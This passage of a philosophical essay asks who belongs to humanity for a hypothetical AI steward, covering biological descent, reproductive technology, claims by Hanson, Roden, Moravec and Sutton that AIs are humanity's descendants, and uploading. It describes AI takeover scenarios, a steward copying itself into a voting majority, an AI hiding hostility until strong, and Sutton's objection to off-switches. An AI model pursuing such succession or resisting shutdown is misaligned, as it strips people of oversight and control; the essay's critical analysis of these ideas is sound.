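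The founders' descendants could become a new species without anyone noticing when. Each generation might have children easily with the generation before, while people born 5,000 years from now could not have had children with the founders. If the steward picked a year in which the old species ended, some mother would belong to a different species from her daughter. Palaeontologists do divide continuously changing lineages into named species, but gaps in the fossil record help them choose where to divide, and a steward with complete birth records would have no such gaps.

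The biologist Michael Ghiselin and the philosopher David Hull, in papers published in 1974 and 1978 respectively, argued that it is a mistake to look for traits that define a species. Gold is a kind of thing, so any atom with 79 protons is gold, wherever it came from. They thought a species was more like a particular nation or a particular oak, which begins at some time and place, changes, and eventually ends. Organisms are parts of a species because of their place in its lineage, and they need not share any trait. Hull accepted that if an animal exactly like an extinct pterodactyl evolved again from different ancestors, it would be a new species.

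On this view, the first people from the laboratory are not *Homo sapiens*, even if their genomes are typical, and Tomas's descendants do not leave the species merely by becoming strange. The recursive rule gives the same results, but the two can give different answers when a lineage divides. Suppose settlers on Mars stop having children with people on Earth, and after 200,000 years the two groups no longer can. The biologist Willi Hennig proposed that a species ends when it splits, and that two new ones begin. By that convention *Homo sapiens* would be extinct, even though both groups survived. Other biologists let one branch keep the old name, which would exclude the people of either Mars or Earth from the species.

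The steward needs no such convention if it follows descent. The founders and all their descendants form what biologists call a clade. A clade keeps all its members however many times it splits, so the populations of both planets still belong to it.

### What makes someone a parent

So far the rule has taken for granted that everyone knows who a child's parents are. Reproductive medicine is making this less obvious.

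Embryo editing is the easiest case, because the edited child still has the same two parents. Cathy Tie, the head of the New York startup Origin Genomics, wants to correct inherited diseases before birth. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes how the company tests gene editors on stem cells from donated embryos to find out which might repair a mutation safely. Making babies from edited embryos is illegal in the United States, and the Chinese scientist He Jiankui went to prison for three years after announcing in 2018 that he had edited embryos that became babies. Editing a patient's own tissues after birth, which also leaves parentage unchanged, is already in clinical use. But KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* points out that these patients can still pass the original mutation to their children.

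Mitochondrial donation gives a child DNA from a third person. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, carry a little DNA of their own, which children get only from their mothers. Faults in it can kill. In the British version of the technique, doctors fertilise the mother's egg and a donor's egg with the father's sperm. They then remove the nuclear material from both and put the parents' material into the donor's egg, which has healthy mitochondria. SciTechDaily's *DNA From Three People Creates Healthy Babies Free of Genetic Disease* (2025) reports eight births to seven mothers. Reporter.gr's *Βρετανία*, a Greek news report, adds that the clinic had treated 22 families and that mitochondrial DNA makes up about 0.1 per cent of the genome. Doctors detected none of the mother's faulty mitochondria in five of the babies. Samples from the other three contained 5 to 20 per cent,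 below the level thought dangerous.

These eight children are humanity's descendants whichever contributors count as parents, because all the contributors are human. But suppose two people from the laboratory's community have a child using an egg from Ines with its nucleus removed. If any contribution of DNA makes someone a parent, Ines's 0.1 per cent makes the child a descendant of humanity, along with everyone descended from the child. Under a scoring system, we would also have to decide whether to give Ines a third of the parentage or a thousandth. The simplest solution is to require a parent to supply a substantial share of the DNA in the nucleus. This rule would exclude the child and match British law, which does not treat the mitochondrial donor as a parent.

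Record-keeping is a more immediate problem. *线粒体替代疗法安全性引发争议* (刘, 2026), a Chinese news article, summarises a *Nature* investigation into clinics that sell mitochondrial replacement as an infertility treatment to women without mitochondrial disease. One clinic in Kyiv charges from $7,400. The evidence that it works is thin. One study reported 6 births among 25 participants and another 1 among 30, and neither had a control group. Doctors fear that many children have been born this way with nobody following their health. If nobody tracks these children now, a steward in a thousand years may lack reliable records of who contributed DNA to whom.

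Eggs made from skin cells would further complicate parentage. In September 2025 Shoukhrat Mitalipov's team at Oregon Health & Science University reported putting the nucleus of a skin cell into a donor egg whose own nucleus had been removed. A skin cell has 46 chromosomes and an egg should have 23, so the team prompted the egg to discard half. They made and fertilised 82 such eggs. About 9 per cent grew for six days, to the stage at which an embryo could implant in the womb. The embryos had abnormal chromosomes because the egg discards them more or less at random. The researchers expected clinical use, if it proved possible, to be at least a decade away.

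If the method is perfected, two men could have a child who is genetically related to both, and one person could in principle supply both the egg and the sperm. Neither possibility is a problem for the one-parent rule, but frozen cells might be. Someone with frozen skin samples from the founders could produce any number of their first-generation descendants 10,000 years later. Biological descent doesn't limit who may create descendants or how many, so a steward that gave every descendant a vote would need some limit to stop an organisation from creating descendants to gain votes.

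A synthetic human genome would not be inherited from any parent. In 2025 the British charity Wellcome gave £10 million to a five-year project, led by the biologist Jason Chin, to develop tools for building human DNA from chemical ingredients. An early goal is to build one complete synthetic chromosome, about 2 per cent of the genome. The researchers are working with cells in dishes and do not plan to make people.

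Suppose that a later laboratory able to make people read the DNA of one of Ruth's eggs, stored the sequence on a computer, printed it chemically and used it to conceive a child. No cell or molecule passed from Ruth to the child, yet no genetic test could distinguish the child from an ordinary daughter. A rule that requires living cells would exclude her. This looks arbitrary, because an ordinary child's DNA is also nearly all copied, and very few of the atoms in a baby came from the egg or the sperm. But if copying through a computer is good enough, the rule starts to become less biological, because Ruth's upload is also a copy of something in her body, made through a computer. A defender of biological descent can reply that a genome, unlike a brain scan, can grow into a new organism, and this is probably the best place to draw the line. The rule would then require that a new living body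 be started from a parent's genome, by whatever route.

A definition based on biological descent must also be limited to organisms. Laboratories still grow cells from a tumour that doctors took from Henrietta Lacks in 1951. Those cells literally descend from hers, but no one thinks a steward should consult them.

### Who stays in and who is left out

A major advantage of biological descent is that nobody can lose membership. Tomas's great-grandchildren would still belong even if they had gills, lived under the sea and despised the founders' religions, politics and music. Neither a majority of the other members nor the steward could expel them by deciding that they were no longer really human. A rule that required good behaviour or familiar opinions would let whoever interpreted it get rid of opponents, and a powerful AI would be a particularly dangerous interpreter.

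Keeping hostile descendants as members doesn't oblige the steward to obey them. If the people under the sea planned to exterminate everyone on land, the steward could keep treating their illnesses while refusing them a vote on defence. The rule would cause real harm only if membership automatically brought authority.

The exclusions under biological descent are harder to accept. Juno has no biological parent, so it does not count as a descendant, whatever it feels and however much Ruth taught it. One might answer that Ruth is Juno's parent because she made it, but that replaces biological descent with descent by making. Recognizing adoption would also include Juno, but that would require a second rule.

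Whether the upload belongs depends on whether it is still Ruth, which birth records cannot settle. Suppose the steward decides that it is. If the upload then has a clinic fertilise eggs that Ruth froze when she was young, the children belong, but a new mind that the upload designs with Juno from both their memories and raises for twenty years does not. The boundary can be odd here, because the upload might love the children and the new mind equally and live with them all.

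Such exclusions would be rare at first but might not stay rare. If designed minds came to make up most of the digital population that Greaves and MacAskill allow for, a steward that recognised only biological descent would leave out almost everyone.

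## Descent by making: are designed AIs our offspring?

Under a rule of descent by making, Juno belongs to humanity because Ruth made it. A being is a member if the founders, or something they made, caused and shaped it, whether it consists of cells, software or anything else. Like biological descent, the rule is recursive, so a mind that Juno designs belongs too, as does any mind that it designs in turn.

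Robin Hanson, an economist who worked in AI research from 1984 to 1993, thinks AIs are literally humanity's descendants. Most people would call an AI its maker's child only as a figure of speech. If Hanson is right, people who count humanity's descendants as members of humanity have no good reason to count only the biological ones.

### Hanson's argument from selection

In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, a post on his blog, Hanson begins with the general theory of Darwinian selection, of which the evolution of plants and animals is one case. If some things tend to cause later things that resemble them, and the later things have the same tendency, then things of this sort will spread wherever they can. Hanson calls the similar later things "descendants" and insists that this is the word's technical meaning, which doesn't mention DNA.

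Humans pass on traits through culture as well as DNA. Ruth gave Tomas her DNA, but she also taught him to speak, to queue and to keep promises, and he could have learned those things from a stranger. Hanson therefore defines a person's "genes" as whatever parts of them code for their own behaviour and their descendants'. In his Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he holds that most human "genes" have been in culture for at least the last ten thousand years. In his blog post, he says cultural evolution has dominated for many hundreds of thousands of years. He doesn't explain in either piece how to measure the shares carried by DNA and culture, but his argument requires only that culture carries much of what we pass on.

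Hanson argues that people give AIs human tendencies, including laughter, friendship, music, markets and law, because they want AIs to work with them and share their world. AIs that help build better AIs will tend to pass these tendencies on. Humans will then have caused later things that resemble them and that go on causing similar things, which is all the definition requires. AIs are therefore descendants in the same sense as Tomas, although their inheritance is only cultural.

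Hanson argues that people who fear human-level AIs as rivals are applying the wrong instinct. Evolved creatures, he says, are wary of rivals who live alongside them, even similar ones, but indulge their descendants, even very different ones. In his view, human-level AIs are our future descendants, not an existing rival tribe. He compares people who fear them to someone who would forbid anyone to leave Earth because settlers in space, with so much more room, might one day dominate. He allows that some hostility might make sense for people who expect their own descendants to be badly suited to space. With AI, that exception could cover most families, since few have any part in building it. Hanson would probably answer that AIs inherit a culture to which everyone has contributed.

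### Pebbles, viruses and novels

Hanson accepts the odd consequences of his definition. If Ruth kicks a pebble and it knocks other pebbles in the same direction, the moving pebbles are her descendants. They share almost nothing with her, and friction soon ends the line. A computer virus that copies itself is a better descendant, especially if it can alter its copies, because the line might then last longer. A novel resembles its author in some ways and may lead other writers to write similar ones, so those writers and their books are the author's descendants too.

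Hanson counts the similar things that something causes as its descendants. If Ruth persuades an elderly neighbour to take up her habits, the neighbour can become her descendant despite being born before her. Ruth is also her own descendant, because Hanson counts later versions of a thing among the similar things it causes. This definition is too broad to be a steward's membership rule, because the steward would have to look after avalanches as well.

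Hanson ranks descendants by how much they are worth indulging. He favors those that inherit more features from us, most need our support, do the least harm to our other descendants, and seem likely to reproduce and spread widely in many different circumstances. He expects advanced AIs to do well by these standards, mainly because they already take in nearly all the human culture they can.

All four marks come in degrees, and Hanson gives no weights for combining them. They can also conflict, since a mind able to spread across the galaxy by itself hardly needs support. If the steward applied them to people, it would rank a childless man below his sister who has children. They could help someone choose which new minds to create, but they are a poor basis for deciding who already belongs.

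### Which lineage, and why care?

One reader who replied to Hanson's post pointed out that very few evolutionary biologists would use the word this way. In biology, "gene" almost always refers to DNA, and a descendant is an offspring, an offspring's offspring, and so on. Hanson can define his terms as he likes, but people who hear that AIs are "literally" their descendants will apply to AIs the feelings they have about their grandchildren, and the technical definition does not justify those feelings.

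*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), by a writer on memetics (the study of culture as something that copies itself), goes further. It argues that humans carry many lines of inheritance, including DNA, culture and gut bacteria, each with its own generations, and that calling AIs our descendants without naming the line muddles them together. Under Hanson's scheme, the writer adds, even excreted gut bacteria would count as our descendants. AIs will inherit our culture, but our DNA will gain nothing. Hanson sees people's protests against being replaced as a huge evolutionary mistake, whereas the memetics writer sees one lineage resisting competition from another.

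This is the best objection to Hanson's classification, and it applies directly to the steward. If Juno's line and Tomas's line need the same land and electricity, the steward can use selection theory to describe the contest but not to determine which line is humanity's. Someone has to choose one line, or both, for reasons outside the theory.

Hanson's readers also asked why anyone should care about AI descendants. Many people care about biological descendants because of instinct and tradition, and one reader argued that applying the word "descendant" to AIs doesn't extend that concern to them. Another doubted that people value descendants as such, saying that they love particular people and feel attached to humanity because of traits that humans share. A third asked why a therapsid, an extinct ancestor of mammals, should have cared whether the world 200 million years later had mice or mouse-like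 creatures descended from a lizard.

The therapsid question is hard for Hanson to answer from selection theory alone, because a trait isn't good just because natural selection favours it. Selection favours infanticide in lions, for example. His stronger argument is that we should be consistent. We already accept that our great-grandchildren will have strange values, have more money than we do and eventually take our jobs. He asks why, if we accept this in Tomas's line, we shouldn't accept it in Juno's.

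### Thirteen conversations and a poll

In 13 recorded conversations, Hanson put this question to people who worry about risks from AI, including the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the AI forecaster Katja Grace and the investor Jaan Tallinn. According to *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, his summary of the conversations, most accepted that future human-level AIs would be our descendants. Most also accepted that biological descendants usually gain power over earlier generations, win conflicts with them and abandon some of their values, but they still objected to AIs doing the same.

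Some doubted that AIs would be conscious, because they are made of different material from us, and thought that without consciousness they would be unworthy successors however they behaved. They were adding sentience as a requirement for a worthy successor, not disputing that AIs could be our descendants because we made them.

Others expected AIs' values to drift much further than biological people's, because slow-changing DNA fixes some human values. Hanson replies that most of the values we cherish came from culture, and that anyone worried about drift should object less to AIs whose core values are hard to change. But culture has only ever shaped human brains. Great-grandchildren with very odd opinions would probably still feel fear and affection, while a designed mind might not.

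The last objection was that AIs might have much shorter generations, which would make society change faster. Hanson tested this with a poll on X about a technology that would produce human adults in two years instead of twenty, making social change ten times faster. Only about 14 per cent said they would mind. He concluded that the complaint about speed rests on an unstated belief that biological humans are intrinsically special.

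The poll doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The respondents were X users who happened to see the question and chose to reply, so the 14 per cent figure doesn't estimate public opinion. They were also not the people who had raised the objection, and those people might have minded fast-maturing humans just as much. Answers to a hypothetical also depend on what people picture, and respondents may have pictured a convenience for tired parents rather than a society that changes beyond recognition several times in one life. The poll does suggest that some people are untroubled by speed alone. A better test would draw a random sample, ask half about fast-maturing humans and half about fast-changing AIs, and compare the answers.

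More broadly, Hanson thinks people disagree because some feel more partial than others towards humans over AIs, and that this partiality also influences their factual beliefs. In his view, more partial people expect AIs to be more selfish and deceptive, and expect future humans to change less. His evidence is that these opinions tend to go together. But they would also go together if people started from one factual belief, such as that AIs will pursue goals without having anything we would recognise as values. A reader suggested that many of Hanson's opponents believe this.

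### Roden's wide descent

In *The Disconnection Thesis* (2013), the philosopher David Roden asks what it would mean for descendants of present humans to stop being human through technical change. He needs a definition of descent that covers edited children, uploads, AIs and synthetic organisms, because posthumans might come from any of them.

His second reason for looking beyond biology is that technology helped to make us what we are. After people took up dairy farming, for example, selection favoured those who could digest milk as adults. People also depend on languages, legal codes and cities for most of what they achieve. Roden calls the whole network of people and their technology the Wide Human, and reserves "narrowly human" for members of *Homo sapiens*. The network includes anything that depends on it to keep functioning and contributes to it, such as mobile phones, toothbrushes and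 domesticated animals.

He then defines a *wide human descendant* as the result of a technically mediated process that has one of two causes:

- a part of the Wide Human, which may be biological, technological or a mixture;
- an existing wide human descendant.

A wide human descendant becomes *posthuman* if it no longer belongs to the network because of technical alteration. Its wide descendants are posthuman too. Roden calls leaving the network "disconnection", which requires the ability to function and reproduce independently, as an escaped farm animal's offspring might.

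Juno is a wide human descendant because Ruth designed it. It remains part of the network as long as people run its servers and it does useful work in return. If Juno redesigns itself to control a mine and a factory on an asteroid, where it can make its own hardware and build more minds, it becomes posthuman, even with the same memories, tastes and affection for Ruth. Roden deliberately bases his test on Juno's relations to other things because he doubts that there is a human essence to lose.

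| Case | Descendant for Hanson? | Wide descendant for Roden? | Still part of Roden's network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pebble Ruth kicks | yes, but worth almost nothing | no, since kicking uses no technology | no |
| A toothbrush | only if it resembles its maker in some way | yes | yes |
| A neighbour who copies Ruth's habits | yes | not because of the copying | yes |
| Juno on servers that people maintain | yes | yes | yes |
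| Juno on a self-sufficient asteroid | yes | yes | no |

Hanson's definition requires some resemblance, which Roden's doesn't, so a plastic bottle clearly counts as our descendant under Roden's definition but only doubtfully under Hanson's. Unlike Hanson, Roden also describes how a lineage can remain descended from us while ceasing to belong with us, and a steward could use that distinction.

Dependence on the network would be a risky test of membership, however. If members lose their place by becoming self-sufficient, a steward that wants to keep its constituency together has a reason to keep everyone dependent. Self-sufficient settlers on Mars with edited genomes would be a disputed case, because they might have left the network or might have taken part of it with them. A mind built on Juno's asteroid that moved to Ruth's town and found a job would depend on the network and contribute to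 it, yet still be posthuman by ancestry.

Roden also thinks we can't know what posthumans will be like until some exist. He infers that we have an interest in making or becoming them so that we can judge them, though he concedes that the result could be very bad for humans. Anyone responsible for billions of people should be slower to accept that inference, because by the time they learned what posthumans were like, the posthumans would no longer need anyone's permission to act.

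### From Moravec to Sutton

Hanson credits the phrase "mind children" to the AI pioneers Hans Moravec and Marvin Minsky. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec predicted that humanity's "own artificial progeny" would usurp it. He compared the machines of his time to newborns in need of parental care. Once machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, he expected culture to pass from one generation of machines to the next without human bodies. This is very close to what Roden calls disconnection, but Moravec welcomed it. Moravec (1998) recalls predicting in the book that ten-thousand-dollar personal computers would reach humanlike performance in forty years, which would be 2028.

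Brad Leithauser (1989) reviewed Moravec's book for the *New Yorker* in *No Loyalty to DNA*, a title taken from a remark of Moravec's. He admired the book but thought it passed over the hardest question, whether a mind is a kind of machine. Moravec introduces "pleasure" and "pain" as names for a robot's success and danger signals, then drops the quotation marks and writes as though robots felt them. Whether robots do feel pleasure and pain matters a great deal to whether anyone should be glad to be succeeded by them, though it doesn't change who made them.

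Elon Musk says the idea later played a part in the founding of OpenAI. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports his sworn testimony of 28 April 2026 in his lawsuit against the company. Musk said that Google co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist" in 2015, meaning someone who favours humans over digital life. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* reports that he also testified that Page had said it would be fine if AI wiped out all humans, so long as AI survived. This is one man's account, given more than ten years after the event, and Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson dates the quarrel to 2013.

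The physicist Max Tegmark remembers a milder version, quoted in Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, in which Page called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. One can believe that and still think killing every human would be a catastrophe.

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work in AI, has compared AIs to children most explicitly. Landymore quotes him asking whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, a University of Toronto report, says he would regard some AIs, though not self-driving vehicles, more as citizens than as tools. But parents have considerable power over small children, and adults who do the wrong thing face police and courts. The comparison is therefore a better argument for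 treating AIs with concern than for freeing them from control or giving them a vote.

In September 2025 Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AIs or augmented humans will inevitably succeed us. He reasoned that humanity has no unified view of how to run the world, that researchers will work out how intelligence functions and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will in time gain resources and power. He said it is "our choice" whether to call these successors our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or to say that they are not us and be horrified.

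Sutton and Hanson disagree about what kind of claim "AIs are our offspring" is. Hanson treats it as a fact of selection theory, true whether or not anyone likes it. If Sutton is right, whether AIs are our offspring depends on what people decide, so the steward can't find out by tracing who made whom.

Patel replied that kinship would not remove the worry. Nazis were human, he said, and we would be alarmed to learn that future generations would all be Nazis and would inherit our power. He preferred to think of parents who try to give their children good values without planning their careers. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone can agree on. Patel doubted it, but thought parents could still give their children a good education. Sutton then suggested the principle that change should be voluntary.

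### What making alone would let in

Suppose, in a worse version of Patel's example, a company trains an AI on human writing, loses control of it, and the AI kills everyone. The AI inherited our culture and our engineers caused it to exist, so it is a descendant on Hanson's definition and on Roden's. Killing its makers doesn't change who made it, just as a son who murders his parents is still their son. Greaves and MacAskill left open what makes a non-biological being a descendant. If being made by humans is enough, the AI meets the descent half of their definition and would count as human if it also had sufficient moral status.

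The steward also counts as a descendant under this rule, because people made it, presumably out of human knowledge. It therefore belongs to the constituency it serves. If members can vote, so can the steward and every copy it makes of itself. The rule is meant to keep the steward answerable to humanity, but it would let the steward become most of humanity by making enough copies.

Most of the things admitted as descendants would be mundane. Spam filters, chess programs and thermostats all result from human activity, and it is hard to say what the steward would owe them.

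The rule would exclude visitors from another planet, however gentle and wise, because nobody on Earth had any part in making them. But humans will have caused almost everything the steward meets in its first thousand years, so for most practical purposes the rule excludes very little.

Descent by making therefore needs a further condition. An obvious candidate is Hanson's criterion of not harming other descendants. The steward could require good conduct only when it admits a new mind, so that it could never expel a member for becoming inconvenient. This would keep out an openly hostile AI, but one that behaved well until it was strong enough to do harm would be admitted and could not then be expelled. Other writers require that the AI be sentient or, like the entrepreneur Daniel Faggella, that it be a "worthy successor".

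The fact that someone made an AI may explain what they owe it better than it explains whether the AI is part of humanity. Ruth brought Juno into existence and decided what it would want, so if Juno can suffer, she owes it more than a stranger does. She would owe this even if Juno were not part of humanity, and a steward could enforce her obligation without giving Juno any authority.

### How soon, and how many

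The choice of condition will soon become urgent if a survey of experts is roughly right. *Futures with Digital Minds* collected forecasts from 67 people in February and March 2025, defining a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience. The median respondent put the chance that someone would ever create one at 73 per cent.

| By the end of | Median probability that a digital mind exists |
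|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.5% |
| 2030 | 20% |
| 2040 | 40% |
| 2050 | 50% |
| 2100 | 65% |

The organisers recruited partly through groups that study digital minds, and warn that their sample probably contains too many people who find such minds plausible or important. The median estimate for 2040 was about 50 per cent among digital-minds researchers and among experts on AI research and policy, 35 per cent among philosophers and other academics, and 15 per cent among professional forecasters, of whom there were only seven. In a separate survey, the median estimates of AI researchers and of the American public both reached 50 per cent in 2050, the same year as in this survey.

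To forecast growth, the experts had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. They then estimated how long it would take digital minds to match a given number of humans in total *welfare capacity*, the capacity to be benefited or harmed. The median answers were one year for 1,000 humans, two years for a million, five for a billion and ten for a trillion, which is more than a hundred times the present population. The number of digital minds could differ from these figures, since one mind with very great capacities could equal many people. A minority expected much slower growth, so the mean for a trillion was almost 500 years, even excluding those who answered "never".

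The main reason to expect fast growth is that digital minds are easy to copy. A company with enough computers to train one will have enough to run many. By one participant's estimate, a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, so a trillion minds with similar needs would require 10^27, and that much effective computing power might exist by the time the first digital mind does.

Most of the experts expected the first digital minds to come from machine learning rather than brain scans, and most of the early ones to be made by companies. Such minds would be more like Juno than like Ruth's upload. If being made by people were enough for descent, they would all count as our descendants, and so would machines that feel nothing, however many there were. A steward that gave every made mind a vote would have a non-human majority about ten years after the first digital mind came into existence,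 if the median forecasts held and welfare capacity were a fair guide to votes.

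## Continuity of mind: uploads and heavily altered people

A rule of descent lets a steward work out which new beings belong, but not whether an existing member is still there after software has replaced her brain or she has spent six centuries editing her own character. Ruth belongs because she was alive at the founding. If her upload is Ruth, it belongs for the same reason, whatever it runs on. To decide such cases, the steward needs an account of what makes someone the same person over time.

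### Connections and chains

Most writers on uploading take their terms from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who did not discuss uploading himself. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit 1984) starts from direct psychological connections. Ruth today is directly connected to Ruth yesterday if she remembers something she did then, carries out an intention she formed then, or still has a belief, desire or character trait she had then. Parfit calls having such connections *connectedness*. It comes in degrees, because there may be thousands of connections or only one.

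Ruth is *strongly connected* to herself yesterday if she has at least half as many direct connections to that earlier self as nearly all actual people have from one day to the next. Parfit thinks no exact threshold is plausible, but he is willing to say that half is enough. *Continuity* is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness. Ruth today is continuous with Ruth at thirty if she was strongly connected from each day to the next, even if she now has very few direct connections to her thirty-year-old self.

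Parfit needs the chain because people forget. John Locke had suggested that a person reaches back only as far as her memory does, but on that view nobody could forget anything she had done, and Parfit could not remember putting on his shirt that morning. Identity is also transitive, which means that if A is the same person as B, and B is the same person as C, then A is the same person as C. Continuity towards the past has this property, but strong connectedness does not. Parfit (1973) compares continuity to being related to someone, since all our relatives are equally our relatives, and connectedness to being closely related.

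He also asks what has to cause the connections. The narrow version of his criterion requires their normal cause, which for memory includes the survival of the brain. A wider version allows any reliable cause, and the widest allows any cause. Ruth's upload has her memories because a machine scanned her, so it fails the narrow test and passes the other two.

### What is left after a thousand years

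Suppose medicine has stopped Ruth from ageing, and 90 per cent of her direct connections survive each decade. The share left after n decades is 0.9^n.

| Time since the founding | Connections to the founding Ruth that remain |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 90% |
| 70 years | 48% |
| 200 years | 12% |
| 500 years | 0.5% |
| 1,000 years | 0.003% |

If she began with a million connections, about 27 remain after a thousand years. But the chain never comes close to breaking, because she keeps more than 99.99 per cent of her connections from each day to the next.

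People forget most details of an ordinary day within a month but can keep a few childhood memories and habits for life, so a realistic curve would fall faster at first and then flatten. Unless some connections are permanent, though, someone who lives long enough will lose them all. Parfit imagines ageless people whose distinctive connections last about 500 years. When one of them mentions having explored the Himalayas, her listeners can't assume that she remembers the trip or that her character then was anything like her character now. Connections such as knowing how to speak or swim would last, but they aren't distinctive because most people share them.

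The chain also allows much faster change than this. Someone who lost almost half her connections every day would still pass each daily test, but after ten days she would have only about a thousandth of the original ones. A person could therefore spend less than two weeks in a clinic and leave with different memories, aims and loves, while still formally counting as continuous with her earlier self.

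### Whether to follow the chain or the connections

If membership required direct connections to a founder's original self, ageless founders would drop out of the constituency one after another, at no particular moment and without anybody dying. The usual psychological theory does not require connectedness, but according to *Is connectedness necessary to what matters in survival?* (2001), the philosopher David Lewis held that it is necessary both for survival and for what matters in survival. On his view, a body that outlives its connections comes to embody a different person, so the steward would be looking after a succession of people who had all been called Ruth.

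The chain of continuity is the better test of who is included, because it gives a yes or a no and nobody loses their place by growing up or changing their mind. But a steward would be wrong to use it for every purpose. Suppose Ruth, at thirty, signs a contract that gives away her orchard 600 years later. At 630 she has almost nothing in common with the woman who signed, and holding her to the contract is close to holding her to a stranger's promise. Punishing her for an early crime, or giving her extra votes because she is a founder, raises the same problem. If founders have special authority because they know what people wanted when the steward began its work, Ruth at a thousand has as little of that knowledge as anyone else.

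Parfit denies that only continuity matters. He asks readers to imagine learning that in two days they will remember only tomorrow's experiences. Most people would be appalled, even though their memory would still be continuous. They would also mind ceasing to love the people they love, or living so episodically that no project lasted. But Parfit thinks some losses would be good. If hypnosis removed his untidiness, laziness, fear of flying, nicotine addiction and memories of a wretched past, he would be less connected to his earlier self and better off. In his view, the value of a future self depends on how closely connected he is to that person and on what he thinks of that person's features.

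A steward can't leave this judgement to the person who comes out of the clinic, because she will judge by her new standards. Bostrom and Shulman point out that someone who has foolishly edited her desires may no longer want to undo the edit. They suggest letting an earlier saved state of a digital mind review the results and approve or veto the change. A state saved last week would approve each small step, so the drift would continue, while one saved at the founding would let a thirty-year-old forbid whatever she has learned to value by the age of 300. A state from a few decades back might be a tolerable compromise, but the steward would have to wake that earlier self to ask her, and she might not want to be switched off again.

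Changes that other people impose need stricter treatment. An attacker who rewrote Ruth's loyalties in daily steps of 40 per cent would leave the chain intact and control her vote within a fortnight. Parfit's narrow version helps here because it holds that character does not continue through radical, unwanted changes caused by tampering with the brain. A steward could accept unusual causes when the person has chosen them and reject them when she has not. It should not exclude the victim, who still needs its care, but it would be sensible to suspend her power to give instructions.

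### Three ways to upload a person

In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) applies Parfit's ideas to minds that move from brains to computers. In *destructive* uploading, technicians freeze a brain, slice it, record the neurons and their connections layer by layer, and load the result into a computer model. In *gradual* uploading, tiny devices each attach to one neuron, learn its function, and replace it, until none of the original cells remain. In *non-destructive* uploading, the original brain survives.

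Before asking whether an upload is Ruth, one has to ask whether it is conscious. The philosopher David Chalmers admits that nobody knows how a silicon system could be conscious, but he says the same is true of neurons and sees no difference in principle between them. In his main argument, he imagines replacing a brain piece by piece with parts that work in exactly the same way. Consciousness might vanish suddenly, fade out, or stay. If it vanished suddenly, replacing one tiny part would have ended it entirely, which seems very unlikely. If it faded, there would be people with almost no experience left who behaved normally and sincerely said that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that a conscious being could be so wrong about its own experience, so he concludes that consciousness stays.

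The argument depends on parts that copy the originals perfectly, and Chalmers acknowledges that he is assuming such parts are possible. He also predicts that people will stop doubting that their partly uploaded friends and relatives are conscious once they live with them. He may well be right, but a steward should give this little weight. The replacements would make Ruth say the same things whether or not she felt anything, so her reassurances are not evidence either way, and the argument has to rest on how implausible the alternatives are.

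### The case for gradual uploading

A conscious upload might still be a different person from the original. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin would have the same kind of experiences, but if someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would be dead. Having the same organisation as Chalmers is therefore not enough to be him.

He sets out two arguments with opposite conclusions. In the argument from non-destructive uploading, a machine copies Dave without hurting him. There is then BioDave, who has the old body, and DigiDave, who runs on a computer. Most people would say that BioDave is Dave and keeps Dave's friends and possessions. But if DigiDave is not Dave when the body survives, it is hard to see how destroying the body could turn him into Dave. By this argument, destructive uploading kills the person who is uploaded.

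In the argument from gradual uploading, a silicon circuit replaces 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. It seems absurd to say that he dies in any given month. If he survives each replacement, he survives all of them, because identity carries over from one step to the next. If one replacement did kill him, it could be divided into smaller and smaller steps until the loss of a single neuron would have to be fatal, but people lose neurons all the time and survive.

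Chalmers then shortens the process from years to hours. If Dave stays awake throughout, replacing a few neurons at a time does not interrupt his consciousness, so he has one continuous stream of experience. Chalmers thinks this is a very strong reason to say that Dave remains the same person. The process can be shortened further to minutes, then seconds, until the whole brain is replaced at once. This is destructive uploading, and the argument suggests that Dave survives it.

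The two arguments can't both be sound. Chalmers thinks the best reply for those who believe uploading is survival is that a non-destructive scan splits Dave, so that he survives as both the biological person and the upload. He thinks their opponents' best reply is that the intermediate stages of gradual uploading matter to survival, much as a ship remains the same ship if carpenters replace its planks over the years but not if they build a replica beside it. Chalmers leans towards optimism and is reasonably confident that gradual uploading is a form of survival, but says he would hesitate before a destructive scan.

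Wiley and Koene (2015) argue in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* that the two procedures are equivalent in preserving identity, so nobody should trust one and fear the other. This conclusion reassures only people who already trust gradual replacement, because someone who is sure that the scan kills can accept the equivalence and come to fear both.

### Organisms and copies

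The philosopher Eric Olson would say that Ruth can't become software by any method, fast or slow. He holds that each of us is a human animal, and that psychology has nothing to do with what keeps an animal in existence. Ruth was once a fetus with no memories or plans, and if an accident left her in a permanent vegetative state, she would still be the patient in the bed. Both facts conflict with the theory that she lasts only as long as her chain of memories and intentions. An upload is not an animal, so it isn't Ruth. If the upload process leaves her body unharmed, the case is easy for Olson, because the animal is still alive and nothing has left it.

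Olson's view works well for hospital patients and babies but less well for transplants. If surgeons moved the thinking part of Ruth's brain into another body, and the patient woke up asking for Tomas, most people would say that Ruth had moved to the new body. Olson has to say that she is the body left behind, without that part of its brain.

Another philosopher, Susan Schneider, thinks that an upload is a copy. Ordinary objects move through space along a continuous path, but for the upload to be Ruth, she would have to leave her skull and turn up in a computer across the room. Technicians could also send the same file to ten computers at once. Schneider is pessimistic about gradual uploading too. Her objection is strong if the devices transmit the brain's work to a distant machine. It seems weaker if the new circuits take the place of the old neurons inside the brain, because the brain then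 stays where it is while its parts change, as the parts of living bodies do.

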